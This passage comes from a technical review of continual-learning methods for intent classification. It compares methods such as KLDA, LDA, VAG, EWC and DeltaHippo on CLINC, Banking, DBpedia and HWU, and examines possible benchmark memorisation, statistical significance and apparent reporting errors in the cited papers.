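3. It treats the current model as a teacher. The student is a copy with the updated fast block and the new weights.
4. It trains only the new weights, on texts that the models write themselves, until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's. A reward also encourages the student to continue the teacher's texts as the teacher did.
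5. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleep phases added to the fast block.

This combines distillation with pseudo-replay, but the student has more capacity than its teacher. The new weights store the recent knowledge, so it does not overwrite what the slower block holds. A router selects which of the added weights process a given input. For the bank, the router would have to send a message about a lost card to the weights that hold January's intents, much as L2P has to select the right prompt.

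Behrouz and colleagues tested this phase on CLINC, Banking and the 70-class version of DBpedia, with Llama 3 models of about 3 and 8 billion weights. They left out the full method's "dreaming" phase, which is a form of self-training. Hope with sleep was more accurate on all three datasets than in-context learning, EWC, InCA and Hope without sleep. The paper shows the accuracies as charts rather than numbers.

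The ranking is less impressive than it looks because the baselines include no classifier based on class statistics, such as KLDA. On Banking, KLDA's ensemble with the much smaller BART-base reached 93.03%, 8 points above InCA with Mistral-7B, so beating InCA doesn't show that the sleep method beats KLDA. *Nested Learning* ran the same comparison for Hope without sleep and used the best published results as baselines, so some of them may also come from different backbones.

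### What the models may already know

All four benchmarks were public years before Llama 3.1 appeared in 2024. If its pretraining data included their labelled texts, the model could partly be recalling answers instead of learning classes from the prompt.

The names-only scores in the CIS experiments show how much Llama could do before it saw any examples. On the 14-class DBpedia it reached 93.36%, and CIS scored slightly lower with seven texts per class, so this benchmark says almost nothing about learning new classes. On CLINC, the examples added 11 points, and on Banking 29. (A fourth dataset, Reuters news, can't help here. Its names-only score is identical to the score for full fine-tuning, 92.55 ± 0.48, which is probably a copying error.)

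A high names-only score does not prove contamination, because a model that knows what an album is can label an article about one as *Album* without having seen the dataset. CLINC's intent names are similarly plain. The score combines this general knowledge with anything the model has memorised. Llama scored only 50% on Banking, so any memorised labels helped it little with that prompt. Larger models can memorise more, so this result doesn't apply to them.

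BART dates from 2019 and the Banking dataset from 2020, so BART can't have seen Banking in pretraining, and KLDA's 93.03% with BART on that dataset can't come from memorised labels. This argument doesn't rule out memorisation for InCA, CIS or the sleep method, which all use later models.

Replacing the intent names with arbitrary codes would make memorised labels useless, but it would also remove the meaning that in-context learning legitimately uses. A cleaner test would keep the names and have people write new messages for the same intents after the model's training cutoff. If the model were clearly less accurate on the new messages than on the public test set, and the new messages were no harder, memorisation would be the likely reason. The bank can already run such a test, because its customers' messages have never been public.

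## How do the families compare on CLINC, Banking, DBpedia and HWU?

Momeni and colleagues give the most complete comparison on these four benchmarks. They ran plain fine-tuning and nine incremental methods on BART-base without a replay buffer. The table gives accuracy over all classes after the last task, averaged over three runs with differently shuffled classes. The last column gives each method's largest standard deviation across runs on any of the four datasets.

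| Family | Method | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain fine-tuning | 42.06 | 31.80 | 43.45 | 30.95 | 3.37 |
| Weight penalty | EWC | 45.73 | 38.40 | 44.99 | 34.01 | 3.46 |
| Distillation | Previous model as teacher | 36.33 | 27.40 | 42.10 | 25.46 | 2.40 |
| Learned prompts | L2P | 30.66 | 31.45 | 23.52 | 24.04 | 2.46 |
| Pseudo-replay | LAMOL | 58.42 | 42.60 | 48.61 | 44.85 | 1.82 |
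| Pseudo-replay | VAG | 76.42 | 59.34 | 65.40 | 56.88 | 1.52 |
| Class statistics | Nearest class mean | 83.60 | 71.10 | 75.70 | 73.30 | 0.00 |
| Class statistics | LDA | 93.71 | 89.09 | 93.42 | 86.41 | 0.00 |
| Class statistics | KLDA | 95.90 | 92.23 | 94.13 | 87.27 | 1.39 |
| Class statistics | KLDA, ensemble of five | 96.62 | 93.03 | 94.53 | 89.78 | 0.12 |
| Reference | Joint training | 95.33 | 91.36 | 94.83 | 88.60 | 0.32 |

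The incremental methods rank in the same order on all four datasets, from the KLDA ensemble at the top down to plain fine-tuning. Only the bottom two, distillation and L2P, change places. L2P comes last on three datasets, but on Banking it beats distillation and is level with plain fine-tuning.

Nearest class mean, the weakest class-statistics method, beats VAG, the best method that keeps training the backbone, by 7 to 16 points, which is far more than the variation between runs. Some smaller differences are within that variation. On DBpedia, for example, EWC leads plain fine-tuning by 1.5 points, but both vary by more than 2.5 points from run to run.

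The ensemble helps most on HWU, where it scores 2.5 points higher than a single KLDA model and cuts the standard deviation from 1.39 to 0.09. The single model beats LDA, which has no kernel, by less than a point on HWU.

### The share of the gap that each method closes

Plain fine-tuning and joint training mark the two ends of the scale, so a method's progress between them is

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{plain}}}{A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{plain}}} .$$

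On CLINC, VAG closes (76.42 − 42.06) / (95.33 − 42.06) = 64.5% of the gap.

| Share of the gap closed (%) | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 6.9 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Distillation | −10.8 | −7.4 | −2.6 | −9.5 |
| L2P | −21.4 | −0.6 | −38.8 | −12.0 |
| LAMOL | 30.7 | 18.1 | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| VAG | 64.5 | 46.2 | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Nearest class mean | 78.0 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 |
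| LDA | 97.0 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| KLDA | 101.1 | 101.5 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| KLDA, ensemble of five | 102.4 | 102.8 | 99.4 | 102.0 |

A negative share means the method did worse than no protection. LDA closes 96% to 97% of the gap on every dataset, while VAG does much better on CLINC than on the other three. Most of the gain within the class-statistics family comes from the shared covariance matrix, which closes another 19% to 35% of the gap after the class means. The kernel and the ensemble together add only 2% to 7%.

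### Why plain fine-tuning scores 42% on CLINC

Plain fine-tuning scored 40% on CLINC, although other studies found that it forgets nearly everything. A model that classified the last of the ten tasks perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 10%.

The output format probably explains this. Momeni and colleagues took their code for plain fine-tuning, EWC, distillation and L2P from the public repository of Shao and colleagues, which has two versions of each method. One trains a row of weights for each class, and the other trains BART to write the class name. Momeni and colleagues do not state which version they ran. The table shows their scores beside those that Shao and colleagues published for both versions.

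| Final accuracy (%) | One row per class (Shao) | Writing the name (Shao) | Version not stated (Momeni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC, plain fine-tuning | 7.37 | 37.63 | 42.06 |
| CLINC, EWC | 7.67 | 44.23 | 45.73 |
| CLINC, distillation | 9.39 | 36.51 | 36.33 |
| CLINC, L2P | 3.32 | 43.84 | 30.66 |
| Banking, plain fine-tuning | 14.43 | 26.88 | 31.80 |
| Banking, EWC | 14.51 | 29.99 | 38.40 |
| Banking, distillation | 14.59 | 21.36 | 27.40 |
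| Banking, L2P | 1.98 | 34.42 | 31.45 |

Momeni and colleagues almost certainly ran the version in which the model writes the class name. Their scores are close to those for that version and far from the others. The order of the methods also matches, since EWC beats plain fine-tuning and distillation falls below it when the model writes names, as they found on all four datasets. With one row per class, distillation comes out slightly ahead. Momeni and colleagues also say they chose BART because most of their fine-tuning baselines use a generative objective.

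Plain fine-tuning therefore already benefits from writing class names. Measured from the 10% accuracy of a model that knows only the last task, it closes 38% of the gap to joint training on CLINC. EWC closes 42%, LAMOL 57%, VAG 78% and LDA 98%. The ranking stays the same on this scale, but the fine-tuned methods are closer to the class-statistics methods. The original scale also mixes two formats, since joint training used one output row per class instead of writing names.

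### Five other backbones

Momeni and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more language models, again testing the KLDA ensemble against joint training. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy and, in brackets, its lead over joint training of the same model.

| Backbone | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 3 layers | 94.53 (+1.33) | 91.73 (+0.83) | 86.83 (−0.60) | 87.95 (+0.82) |
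| BERT-base | 94.98 (+0.42) | 91.00 (+2.04) | 95.40 (+0.37) | 88.32 (+1.06) |
| BART-base | 96.62 (+1.29) | 93.03 (+1.67) | 94.53 (−0.30) | 89.78 (+1.18) |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.31 (+0.35) | 92.93 (+1.77) | 94.60 (−0.39) | 89.25 (+0.85) |
| T5-3B | 96.04 (−0.82) | 93.77 (+1.47) | 95.33 (+0.73) | 89.31 (−0.99) |
| Mistral-7B | 97.13 (−0.47) | 92.53 (+0.03) | 96.00 (+0.30) | 90.02 (−0.41) |

On the five added backbones, the ensemble is ahead in 14 of 20 cases, and the two methods never differ by more than about two points. The ensemble's average lead is 0.6 to 1.0 points on the four smaller models and close to zero on T5-3B and Mistral-7B. The choice of backbone can matter more than the choice between the two methods. For example, MiniLM scores about 8 points lower than the other models on DBpedia, whether it is frozen or fine-tuned.

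The Mistral results can also be compared with InCA, which uses in-context learning. With Mistral-7B, the KLDA ensemble beat InCA by 2.7 points on CLINC, 7.6 on Banking, 11.8 on DBpedia and 3.4 on HWU. Momeni and colleagues report the same joint training scores for Mistral-7B in the InCA experiments, so both studies evidently used the same data splits. InCA used a much smaller encoder for its class statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

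### Does KLDA beat joint training?

Momeni and colleagues state that with BART-base, the ensemble beats joint training on three of the four datasets. On CLINC it leads by 1.29 points, and gets about 25 of the 750 test texts wrong compared with about 35 for the joint model.

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ texts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which gives 0.66 points for the ensemble and 0.77 for joint training. The standard deviations in the results table do not include this error. They reflect different class orders and random seeds, but the test texts evidently stayed the same, because nearest class mean got an identical score in every run.

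Both models were tested on the same texts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many texts they disagree on. Momeni and colleagues do not report this number. If the models disagree on 20 texts and the ensemble is right on 15 of them, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 40 and the ensemble is right on 25, the chance is about 15%.

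The other backbones add less evidence than independent tests would, because they were all tested on the same texts. The official CLINC test set has 4,500 texts, and using all of them would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points.

The LDA scores may come from a different test set or contain a reporting error. If a method gives the same result in every run, its accuracy must correspond to a whole number of correct texts. The nearest class mean scores meet this condition on all four datasets (for example, 83.60% of 750 is exactly 627), but the LDA scores meet it on none (93.71% of 750 is 702.8, and 89.09% of 1,000 is 890.9). This uncertainty hardly matters for LDA's lead of 10 to 18 points over the class means, but it makes KLDA's lead of 0.7 to 3.1 points over LDA less certain.

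### Was joint training tuned well enough?

Momeni and colleagues trained the joint model for 50 passes over the data in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.001 for the head. They also tried other learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. Shao and colleagues used a tenth of that backbone learning rate and trained for at most 10 passes, using a validation set to decide when to stop. They reached 94.66% with BART-base on the full CLINC test set, close to Momeni's 95.33%.

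The ensemble's lead over joint training is more doubtful on Banking, the only dataset where it leads with every backbone. Casanueva and colleagues reached 93.66% by fine-tuning BERT, while Momeni and colleagues report only 88.96% for joint training of BERT-base and 91.16% for the larger RoBERTa. The test sets differ, but these shortfalls of 4.7 and 2.5 points are larger than the ensemble's lead with either model. A better-tuned joint model would probably erase that lead.

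On these four datasets, a frozen backbone with class statistics keeps no old messages and still scores within about two points of ordinary joint fine-tuning.

### L2P, the kernel width and the labels

Shao and colleagues report that L2P did not converge. With one row per class, it scored 3.32% on CLINC and 1.98% on Banking, less than a model would get by learning only the last task, so it failed to learn the new classes in the first place.

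They copied L2P's settings from the original paper on images, but tried seven penalty strengths for EWC and three weights for distillation. They trained with a learning rate of 0.00001, which suits small adjustments to pretrained weights but may be far too low for new prompt vectors. Momeni and colleagues used the same code and do not mention tuning L2P again. Their low L2P scores are therefore weak evidence against learned prompts on text.

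Shao and colleagues tried three distillation weights and chose the smallest, 0.1. An even smaller weight might have worked better, but it would also have brought the method closer to plain fine-tuning.

KLDA also needs tuning. Momeni and colleagues chose the kernel width for each backbone by experiment and then used it on all four datasets. They say that validation sets are not typically available in class-incremental learning, but they don't say which texts they used to choose the width. If they chose it by test accuracy, KLDA's scores are slightly too high. They also warn that performance can be sensitive to the width. The effect is probably small, because a single value had to work for four datasets. LDA has no width to tune and still comes within 2.3 points of joint training on every dataset, so the case for class statistics does not depend on the kernel.

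Wrong labels could also limit the top scores. On HWU, joint training and the KLDA ensemble score between 87.1% and 90.4% with all six backbones, although the largest has billions more weights than the smallest. Wrong test labels could cause this plateau, but so could texts that fit two intents equally well or a weakness that all the models share. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

A wrong test label lowers every method's score by about the same amount, so it would not change the large differences between families. Wrong training labels might, because a model fine-tuned for fifty passes over the data can memorise a mislabelled text, while a class mean averages it with dozens of correct ones. This could explain part of KLDA's small lead on the smaller backbones, though no experiment has tested it. Relabelling by hand the texts that both methods get wrong would be an easy check, because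 the ensemble misses only about 25 texts on CLINC and 100 on HWU.

### Time and storage

On CLINC with BART-base, KLDA took about 10 seconds to train, nearly all of it spent computing the features. Joint training took about 4 minutes, and incremental fine-tuning took 11 to 23 minutes.

Joint training takes 4 minutes for a single run on all the data, but the bank would have to repeat it every month. If training time is proportional to the number of texts, retraining from scratch after each of the ten tasks takes 4 × 5.5 = 22 minutes in total. The slowest incremental methods take just as long, so incremental fine-tuning saves little or no computation here. KLDA takes 10 seconds for the whole sequence.

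KLDA needs much more storage than the simpler classifiers. For 150 classes, it stores 3.8 million numbers for its random vectors and angles, 0.75 million for the class means and 25 million for the covariance matrix. Momeni and colleagues put the total at about 29.5 million. An ensemble of five stores 147.5 million, more than the 139.5 million weights of BART-base. The last two rows of the table follow from how the methods work.

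| Method | Extra numbers stored (millions) | CLINC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 0.1 | 83.60 |
| LDA | 0.7 | 93.71 |
| KLDA | 29.5 | 95.90 |
| KLDA, ensemble of five | 147.5 | 96.62 |
| Distillation (previous model, during training) | 139.5 | 36.33 |
| EWC (previous weights and their importance, during training) | 279 | 45.73 |

LDA comes within three points of the ensemble with about 1/200 of the storage. LDA may well be the better choice for a bank that adds a few intents a month.

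Momeni and colleagues defend KLDA's size by comparing it with the 38.5 million weights of an output layer that scores every word. But BART uses the same vectors to represent input words and score output words, so this layer adds almost nothing to the 139.5 million weights.

An implementation can also store less than the published total. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, and a random seed can regenerate the random vectors. The assistant needs only the random vectors and the head, about 4.6 million numbers per model, to classify messages, so the bank could keep the covariance matrix elsewhere until new intents arrive.

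### VAG under two protocols

The VAG scores that Shao and colleagues published are consistent with Momeni's, although the data splits differ. On Banking, VAG closes 46% of the gap between joint training and plain fine-tuning of a model that writes out class names, the same share as in Momeni's test. On CLINC it closes 49%, compared with 64.5% in Momeni's test, but Shao and colleagues split CLINC into 15 tasks instead of ten.

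Shao and colleagues also tested ACM, which extends LAMOL with small trainable modules that later tasks can reuse. It came close to VAG on Banking (54.72% against 55.19%) but trailed it by 17 points on CLINC. Momeni and colleagues left ACM out, so their table may understate how close other pseudo-replay methods come to VAG. ACM would still be far behind the class means. Rehearsing 5% of the real old texts, which the replay-free rule forbids, brought VAG to only 74.81% on Banking. LDA reached 89.09% in Momeni's test, though with more training data.

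### Has anyone repeated the KLDA result?

Momeni and Liu republished the same scores in their 2025 survey, so the survey is not a second measurement. Kim and colleagues list both SEQ\* and the KLDA ensemble for three generative models, but part of their table appears to be copied. Their SEQ\* scores for Pythia-410M are identical to those of Zheng and colleagues on all five benchmark groups. Their KLDA scores for Pythia match Momeni's for BART-base on CLINC and Banking. Kim's test sets have 4,500 texts for CLINC and 2,800 for Banking, while Momeni's have 750 and 1,000, so a chance match to the second decimal on both is very unlikely.

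The KLDA scores for the other two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, are not obvious copies, but they lie within 0.4 points of Pythia's on both datasets, whereas Momeni's six backbones differed by up to 2.6 points on CLINC. In the list with Pythia, Llama and Qwen, joint training beats the KLDA ensemble in five of six cases, by as much as 3 points on Banking. If the figures were reliable, this would count against the claim that KLDA surpasses joint training.

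A newer paper with two of the same authors, *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026), gives different scores for the same models. It follows Zheng's protocol and averages three runs. The table compares its scores with two sets of runs by Kim and colleagues.

| Final accuracy (%) | Plain, CLINC | Plain, Banking | SEQ\*, CLINC | SEQ\*, Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
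| Llama-3.2-1B, Kim and colleagues, main runs | 5.89 | 11.56 | 83.72 | 67.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Kim and colleagues, additional runs | 47.56 | 26.98 | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Kim and Choi | 58.24 | 24.90 | 90.41 | 80.28 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Kim and colleagues, main runs | 6.60 | 12.73 | 82.91 | 66.84 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Kim and colleagues, additional runs | 45.51 | 24.54 | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Kim and Choi | 39.00 | 19.90 | 87.79 | 74.47 |

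The additional runs broadly agree with those of Kim and Choi, so the main runs are probably the outlier. Both sets of results also fit Momeni's 42% for plain fine-tuning with BART-base. A recent language model that writes class names evidently retains much more than the last task it learned.

The ranking of the pseudo-replay methods is even less stable. With Llama-3.2-1B on Banking, L2KD scored 51.56% in the main runs of Kim and colleagues, far above plain fine-tuning, but Kim and Choi measured 20.91%, below plain fine-tuning. In Kim and Choi's tests on Banking, LAMOL beat PCLL by 21 points with Llama, but PCLL won by 8 points with Qwen. Choosing between these methods based on a single paper would be risky. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Kim and Choi all found that SEQ\*, which freezes the backbone after the first task, beat every pseudo-replay method they tested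 on both CLINC and Banking.

There are almost no other results on DBpedia and HWU to compare with Momeni's table. Behrouz and colleagues used the 70-class DBpedia but only plotted their accuracies.

### A new method that keeps training the whole model

Kim and Choi also propose DeltaHippo, the strongest recent challenge to freezing the backbone. After each task, the system records the main directions of the inputs that each group of weights received. Later training can change the weights only a little along these directions. A weaker limit applies to all other directions, and removing this weaker limit lowered accuracy on earlier tasks from 82.1% to 79.2%. The system stores average vectors for each class, but no texts and no copy of the old model. When a new class resembles an old one, the system adjusts the training so that the model doesn't assign the old class's messages to the new one.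 It doesn't need the records at test time.

| Final accuracy (%) | SEQ\*, CLINC | DeltaHippo, CLINC | SEQ\*, Banking | DeltaHippo, Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.79 | 87.13 | 74.47 | 82.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.41 | 87.04 | 80.28 | 82.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.93 | 91.68 | 81.11 | 85.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.58 | 92.33 | 78.48 | 87.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.29 | 93.70 | 77.37 | 88.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.08 | 92.53 | 84.59 | 87.80 |

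The two methods perform about equally on CLINC, but on Banking DeltaHippo scores 2 to 11 points higher with all six models. Many of Banking's intents differ only in a detail, and Kim and Choi expect a frozen backbone to struggle with such classes. They measured confusion between similar classes directly only on the relation dataset TACRED. After learning a near-duplicate class, DeltaHippo assigned 2.8% of the older class's test sentences to the newer one, compared with 9% to 40.5% for the other methods.

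However, SEQ\* is a weak representative of the frozen-backbone approach, and Kim and Choi did not test KLDA or LDA. On CLINC, KLDA's ensemble reached 96.62% with BART-base, about 3 points above the best DeltaHippo score, which came from a model with 8 billion weights. Momeni and colleagues used only two thirds of CLINC's training texts, so KLDA's lead did not come from more data. On Banking, the ensemble's 93.03% is nearly 5 points above DeltaHippo's best, but Momeni and colleagues probably trained on about 40% more texts than Kim and Choi. The number of tasks does not explain either difference, because KLDA gives the same classifier however the classes are split into tasks.
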